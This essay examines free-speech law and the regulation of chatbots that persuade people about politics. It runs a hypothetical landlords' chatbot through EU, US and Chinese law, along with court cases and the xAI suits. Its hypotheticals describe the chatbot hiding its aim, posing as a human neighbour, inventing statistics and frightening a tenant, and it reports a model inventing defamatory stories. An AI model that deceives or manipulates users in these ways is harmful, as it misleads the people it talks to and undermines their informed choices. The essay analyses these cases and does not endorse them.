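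In *Automated Propaganda*, Chomanski and Lauwaert (2025) argue that the law should not require such labels for political content. They think people reason badly about politically relevant information, including the fact that a bot wrote something, so labels are unlikely to improve discussion. They also think the threat of coordinated disinformation is overstated. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* gives their first point some support. In two experiments with 11,044 people, labelling the AI-generated images in political news posts made people less likely to believe the posts even when the claims were true.

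Their other objection is that governments would apply the law unevenly. As Brown (2026) explains in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, they expect officials to look harder for signs of AI in politically inconvenient messages, and the temptation grows the more a label reduces belief. This creates a dilemma for supporters of compulsory labels, because there seems little point in requiring labels unless they affect belief, but if they do, governments can use them against critics.

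The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a label can be useful without making people believe less on average. It could reveal that a supposed assault survivor was invented while leaving a sound argument as convincing as before. The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest, because Fisher assigns the duty to platforms rather than calling for a law. A platform can enforce its rules unevenly too, though.

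Fisher exempts people from labeling AI text that they adopt as their own, for example by pasting it into a post. A member of the tenants' union could then publish a chatbot's op-ed without a label. Brown objects that if pasting text counts as adopting it, posting a fake video might count too, and the exception could leave little for the labeling rule to cover.

Uneven enforcement is a bigger danger for posts than for chatbots, because someone has to investigate whether a person or a machine wrote a post, and can choose whom to investigate. It is usually obvious that a company's chatbot is a machine, so there is nothing to investigate, but the label also tells users little. The disclosure that worked best in the experiments was about the chatbot's aim, and it too could be enforced unevenly. An official could decide that the landlords' housing advice is persuasion while the government's own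 is public information. A rule that made every deployer show its actual instructions would leave less to the official's discretion, because it would require a statement of fact, as Mill's poison label does. But someone would still have to check that the instructions the landlords' association showed the tenant were the ones it had given the chatbot.

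## What may the law restrict, and whose freedom of speech is at stake?

A law could force the landlords' association to show the tenant its chatbot's instructions, which the association would rather hide. A law banning the chatbot from arguing against rent control would be a much greater restriction, because it would also keep the argument from people who want to hear it. Whether either law is acceptable depends partly on who has a right to free speech when a machine composes the words.

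American courts have hardly begun to decide whose freedom of speech is at stake. Legislators have passed laws anyway, mostly against chatbots that hide what they are, exploit people or cause serious harm. In both the European Union and the United States, a chatbot may still openly make an accurate but one-sided political argument.

### The chatbot, the developer and the user

Brown considers three possible holders of the right: the chatbot, the company that develops it and the person who uses it.

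The chatbot has the weakest claim to freedom of speech, though some legal scholars defend it. Massaro and Norton think AI systems may become so independent of their makers that the words belong only to the system. Tim Wu objects that a machine doesn't identify with the information it handles and is only a tool for other people's communication. Garvey replies that people often speak from unconscious emotion, without reflecting on what they say. Brown thinks this comparison fails because people can still reflect on their words afterwards and take them back, while it is doubtful that AI systems can endorse or reject anything.

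It is also unclear what such a right would protect. Many philosophers think that only conscious beings have interests, and that current AI systems are not conscious. Brown accepts that nobody can be sure about consciousness, and that some people would grant AI systems rights just in case. But a conscious chatbot would not automatically have an interest in speaking freely. The philosophers Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing people's trust is not bad for a language model, any more than it is for a faulty thermometer.

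The law can also give one party a right in order to protect another, as it does with corporations. But if a chatbot's right exists only to protect people, it is simpler to ask which people it protects and what they need. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," Poland's deputy prime minister said in July 2025, according to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025). Even if he is right, the law might still have to protect much of what chatbots write for the sake of the humans involved.

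Developers have a better claim, because they decide what a model learns from, which requests it refuses and how readily it takes sides. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, Brown says that training a chatbot to refer suicidal users to professional help is at least as expressive as writing a social media platform's moderation rules. But American courts usually treat conduct as expression only if it is meant to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and users may not see a message in a filter that keeps a conversation from becoming too sexual. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it isn't.

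In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026), Stanger and Schneier accuse AI companies of calling a chatbot's output protected speech when a state regulates it, but blaming the machine or the user when it hurts someone. For example, xAI told a court that every choice in building Grok was an expressive act, but said that Grok's praise of Hitler came from a code update independent of the model. This inconsistency is a good reason to hold developers responsible for harm, but it doesn't show that their choices aren't expressive, since newspapers have free speech and can still lose a libel case.

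A company that deliberately trains its chatbot to oppose rent control is expressing a view, so it has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than a company whose chatbot leans the same way by accident. This is an odd result, because users might well object more to the deliberate slant.

Brown's list leaves out the deployer, which in the tenant's case is the landlords' association. The association has a political opinion and has written instructions for the chatbot to argue for it, so it is much closer to an ordinary speaker than the developer is. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped companies from spending money to influence most referendums. An American landlords' association would have the same freedom to campaign against rent control, and would probably keep it when using a chatbot.

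The user has the clearest free-speech claim. Regulating a chatbot can stop her from getting an answer, even if she can still type whatever she likes. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, and American courts have recognised a similar right. The right to receive information applies even when the speaker has no rights. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the technology trade group NetChoice, told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no rights under the American constitution.

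### Can the listener's right support regulation?

Brown uses two hypothetical laws to test the right to receive information. The first would ban the sale of chatbots that explain how to build weapons, invent dangerous conspiracy theories or encourage self-harm. The second would ban the sale of chatbots unless their developers can show that the chatbots are politically unbiased and give diverse viewpoints on controversial issues.

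On one reading, both laws violate the right because they keep users from getting information they asked for. Volokh and colleagues, whom Brown quotes, apply this reasoning to politics. They argue that a law restricting what AI could tell people about abortion or climate change would keep people from arguments they might find persuasive, even if the law looked neutral between viewpoints.

On another reading, the right might require such laws. The philosopher Rubén Marciel bases it on two interests. Citizens need to be well informed to pursue their own political views, and they need their fellow citizens to be well informed too, so that they don't support harmful or unjust policies. If an unregulated market leaves people badly informed, the state may have a duty to intervene, and one of his examples is requiring private media to present different views fairly. As Brown says, people who invoke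 this right to oppose regulation may find that it requires regulation.

The two readings conflict less over the tenant than one might expect. Both rule out a ban on arguing against rent control, because it would take an argument away from her and leave her neighbours with one side. They differ on a duty to give both sides, since the first would leave the content to the chatbot's owner and the second could require balance. Neither gives her much reason to object to a duty to show her the instructions, which would take nothing away from her. The association could still complain that the state was forcing it to speak, but that complaint concerns its own freedom as a speaker.

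Opponents of regulation also argue that listeners can judge for themselves. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that restrictions on AI rest on the assumption that citizens can't see ideas, weigh them and make up their own minds. The free-speech group FIRE says that adulthood "presumes the capacity for judgment, including the freedom to err".

This is a presumption about who should decide, so experiments alone can't refute it. Even if people rarely notice a chatbot's false claims, it doesn't follow that a minister should choose which claims they hear. But the experiments suggest that most adults mainly lack time and information, which would favour laws that give people more information over laws that remove arguments.

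### What have American courts decided?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government, not private companies. A developer may therefore train its chatbot to refuse political questions, but a law requiring such refusals would have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

The Supreme Court protected the right to receive information in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites the case because the foreign senders had no First Amendment rights and the Court relied on the recipients' rights.

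*Lamont* might also count against a law that let chatbots argue about politics only when users asked them to. Like the post office's rule, such a law would make people request political material before they could receive it. But the request would be much less of a burden, since a user could make it in one sentence without putting her name on a government list.

In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American scholars wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The Court accepted that the refusal affected their First Amendment rights but ruled for the government because officials had given a legitimate reason for it. The case is therefore good evidence that listeners have rights, but not that they usually win when they assert them. The decision also depended on the government's unusually wide power over immigration, so it is a weak guide to how a court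 would treat a law on chatbots.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the main authority for developers. Texas and Florida had passed laws to limit how social media platforms moderated posts, partly because they thought the platforms discriminated against conservatives. Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that platforms are "making expressive choices" when they use their own standards to select and order posts. But the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without finally ruling on the laws, and it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether any human with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave moderation decisions to an AI tool.

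Her question applies even more to a chatbot that composes its own sentences. But the landlords' association chose the conclusion, and perhaps that is enough, since a company that hires a copywriter doesn't choose each word either.

An older case, *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), makes it hard to impose a duty to give both sides. The Court ruled that Florida couldn't force newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. If chatbots get similar protection, a state couldn't require the landlords' chatbot to add the tenants' case, even though doing so might help the tenant weigh the two sides.

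The first court to consider a modern chatbot's output in detail did so in a suit against Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. A mother sued after her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive that output.

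In this ruling, Conway left open whether there was any speech for the users to receive, and she didn't decide that chatbot output is unprotected. Some accounts make the ruling sound more final than it was, such as the law firm Akin's summary, titled *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises her analysis as cursory. The case later settled, as Barthold notes, so no appeal court will review her ruling. The case also concerned a child in a crisis, so even a firm ruling might not have applied to an adult asking about rents.

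### xAI against Colorado

xAI put all these arguments to a federal court in April 2026, when it sued to block a Colorado law on AI and discrimination. The law required developers to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters did not discriminate unlawfully. xAI said this would force it to redesign Grok to promote the state's views on fairness. It also said users would receive only "government-approved, sanitized versions" of Grok's answers. Finally, it accused Colorado of favouring one viewpoint, because the law exempted systems that increased diversity or made up for past discrimination.

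The appeal to listeners is less convincing here than for political argument. If an employer uses Grok to screen job applications, the employer is the listener, but the law was meant to protect the applicant, who may never see what Grok wrote about her. A right to receive information gives the employer a claim to Grok's assessment, but not obviously a right to act on it.

The court has not had to decide any of this. On 24 April, the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. The department, xAI and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). A judge barred enforcement of the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. That order followed from the parties' agreement, so it isn't a finding that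 the law violated free speech.

In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and to explain decisions that go against them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law excludes language systems used only to provide information. It would therefore not cover a chatbot that just argues with the tenant about rent control.

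EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was still pending in October and enforcement remained suspended.

xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that produce fake nude images. In September 2026 a judge refused to block that law, but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes this mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. Developers' speech rights therefore remain largely undecided.

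### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some AI manipulation outright. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To come under the main provision, a system has to meet three conditions:

1. **Technique.** It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
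2. **Impaired decision.** The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
3. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The landlords' chatbot could meet the first condition. It poses as a neutral adviser while following a hidden instruction, which looks deceptive even if every claim it makes is true. The second condition is harder to prove because Article 5 concerns decisions, whereas most of the persuasion experiments measured opinions. If the tenant only becomes less supportive of rent control, she may not have made a decision.

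Even if she then votes against rent control, a regulator applying the third condition would have to show that her vote caused significant harm. That would mean establishing that rent control would have been better, which is the question the voters were deciding. Scanlon's objection to letting the state suppress "false" political opinions applies here. The ban works much better if the chatbot frightens her into giving up her flat, because a regulator can measure that loss without taking a side on housing policy.

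The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about the system's aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and lets people evaluate that information and choose freely. Manipulation usually works through covert techniques that undermine people's autonomy. The guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

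This is close to Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence test and has the same gap, because the guidelines don't limit how much accurate information a chatbot may openly give.

A second provision of Article 5 bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, again only if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. It could protect a tenant in severe poverty, but probably not one who is only worried about finding a new flat.

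Article 50 of the Act, on disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A tenants' union that checked its chatbot's op-ed and published it under its own name would therefore not need to label it.

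Neither duty would reveal the landlords' hidden instruction. The EU's regulation on political advertising comes closer, because since October 2025 it has required political advertisements to carry a label and identify their sponsor. Its definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence votes or legislation, even at the local level. A free housing-advice chatbot told to argue against a proposed rent cap might fit that definition. However, legislators wrote the regulation with conventional advertisements in mind, and it isn't clear that a sentence or two in a private conversation counts as a political advertisement.

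The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. For the most advanced models, the code lists four risks that developers should assess and reduce: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The last of these covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially over several exchanges and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, a few months after dropping persuasion from its own risk framework. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

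The code applies to what a model could do on a large scale, so it doesn't help a tenant with a complaint about one chatbot. But it is the only one of these European rules to deal directly with the effect of many small changes of opinion.

### State laws and federal demands in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on persuasion by chatbots. California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is the closest state law to the tenant's case. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. But it applies only if whoever uses the bot also intends to deceive the person about the content of what it says. If the landlords' chatbot pretends to be a neighbour but says only true things about rents, a court might find that the law doesn't apply. The law also doesn't restrict what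 a bot argues if the bot is clearly disclosed as one.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators must tell people that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

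New York has required similar disclosures and crisis procedures since November 2025, and Connecticut's companion-chatbot rules take effect in January 2027, according to Mills. If consumers might be misled, Maine requires businesses to tell them that they are dealing with a chatbot. Utah forbids mental-health chatbots to advertise a product without identifying the advertisement as one. Texas forbids developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

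These laws deal with crises, crimes, sales and false identity, where legislators can describe the harm without judging a political opinion. None of them would make the landlords' association show the tenant its instructions.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers shouldn't intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order.

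This resembles Brown's imaginary law on political bias, but it sets conditions only on what the government buys. A private company can still sell a partisan chatbot to everyone else, and the landlords' association can still use one. But companies that want federal contracts have an incentive to change the models they sell to the public too, because maintaining a separate version costs money.

The order sensibly makes an exception for judgments that users can see, but it would still apply to the landlords' hidden instruction if a federal agency were the buyer. Its neutrality requirement is harder to apply because officials decide which answers count as neutral.

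Federal officials have also pressured the states. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal that named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, proposed a policy statement. A president who opposes state control of chatbot speech can thus use federal power to influence that speech.

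Officials can influence chatbots without passing any law. In 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to AI companies about politically sensitive answers. FIRE sees this as a warning that a single answer could lead to an investigation. In *Don't Jawbone AI Companies*, Mchangama describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's anger at a Google executive after the company's Gemma model invented defamatory stories about her. She told him to "shut it down", and the next day Google disabled consumer access to Gemma.

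Blackburn had a real grievance, because the stories were false. But users lost access without a court weighing their right to receive information against her reputation. Such informal pressure is also hard to challenge, because the company can say it made its own choice.

### China

China regulates both the methods chatbots use and what they say. Since August 2023, generative AI services for the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that endangers the state or spreads harmful falsehoods. Services able to influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

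Separate rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required these services to remind users that they were talking to AI, and banned emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions. It also prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact or make people dependent.

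These rules go further than European or American law on emotional manipulation, because the draft banned it without requiring anyone to show significant harm. They would matter most if the landlords used a companion chatbot that befriended the tenant before bringing up rents. They would probably not cover a plain housing-advice service, though the general rules on content would still apply.

A country can therefore protect people from manipulation while giving them very little freedom to hear opposing arguments. A tenant in China might be safer than one in California from a chatbot that exploits her loneliness, but she has no comparable legal right to hear criticism of the government's housing policy.

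### Which rent-control chatbot would be unlawful?

The table applies these laws to five versions of the landlords' chatbot. It shows the most likely reading of each law, because courts have not yet applied most of them to political persuasion by a chatbot.

| What the chatbot does | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues openly, using accurate facts | Lawful, perhaps with a political-advertising label | Lawful | Depends on what officials allow |
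| Uses accurate facts but hides its aim | May have to name its sponsor | Probably lawful if it says it is a bot | Depends on what officials allow |
| Invents a figure about empty flats | Banned only if a seriously harmful decision is likely | Probably lawful in political debate | Probably unlawful |
| Poses as a human neighbour before a vote | Unlawful | Unlawful if it also deceives her about the content | Unlawful |
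| Frightens her into giving up her flat | Probably banned | Might break consumer-protection law | Probably unlawful |

Legal systems differ in how they treat political falsehoods such as the invented figure. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honours, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that false statements have no First Amendment protection. American law does punish some lies, such as fraud, defamation and deceptive advertising. But a state would find it difficult to impose a general ban on false statistics about housing policy, and a government with that power might use it first against its critics' statistics.

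The hidden instruction is the most troubling case in the table, because it may be lawful even though it deprives the tenant of information she would probably want. An American state could try to require disclosure. In *Bellotti*, the Court suggested that the law may require advertisements to identify their source, so that people can judge the arguments better. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. There is a stronger case for requiring disclosure from an organised campaign than from one person with a leaflet, but a law that required all instructions to be public could apply to both. A volunteer who sets up a small chatbot to argue for rent control might then have to publish her name and her drafts.

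Stanger and Schneier want a law requiring disclosure of machine-generated political communication, so that citizens know when no person chose the words. Such a law would be easier to defend in court than a ban. But an AI label alone would probably have little effect, and a rule that also required disclosing the chatbot's aim and sponsor would burden the speaker more.

Even that rule might not cover a developer's own slant. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to lean against rent control because its managers sincerely think rent control is harmful. The company would have no outside sponsor to name and perhaps no written instruction to show. The EU might treat the slant as a systemic risk if the model were advanced enough and the effect large enough. In the United States, the company could say that it was expressing an opinion, as a newspaper does.

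### Open, accurate and one-sided

Suppose the association's chatbot now says at the start that it is an AI system, that the landlords pay for it, and that it will argue against rent control. It then gives her more accurate claims than she can check, all against rent control. This meets the Commission's description of lawful persuasion and breaks none of the American laws described here, even though the chatbot is probably persuasive in large part because it makes so many claims.

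A legislature could limit the length of a political chatbot's replies or the number of claims in them. Such a limit would be easier to defend than a ban on certain conclusions because it wouldn't favour either side's opinion. But the legislature would have to treat accurate information as harmful when there is too much of it, and the limit would apply even when a tenant had asked for every argument the landlords have. American courts would want to know why a chatbot should face a limit that a book or a website doesn't.

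One argument for restricting chatbots in particular is that they reply to objections at once and their critics can't see what they say. This argument would be stronger if researchers had shown that hearing many accurate claims makes people judge worse, and not just change their minds more.

Legislators might instead try to ensure that people hear the other side. *Tornillo* makes it hard for an American state to require the landlords' chatbot to present the tenants' case, but a city could pay for a public chatbot that presents both sides, much as some countries pay for public broadcasting. Marciel's reading of the right to information would support this, and the landlords would remain free to argue their case. The city would have to keep its officials from writing the chatbot's instructions, especially if the council had proposed the rent cap.
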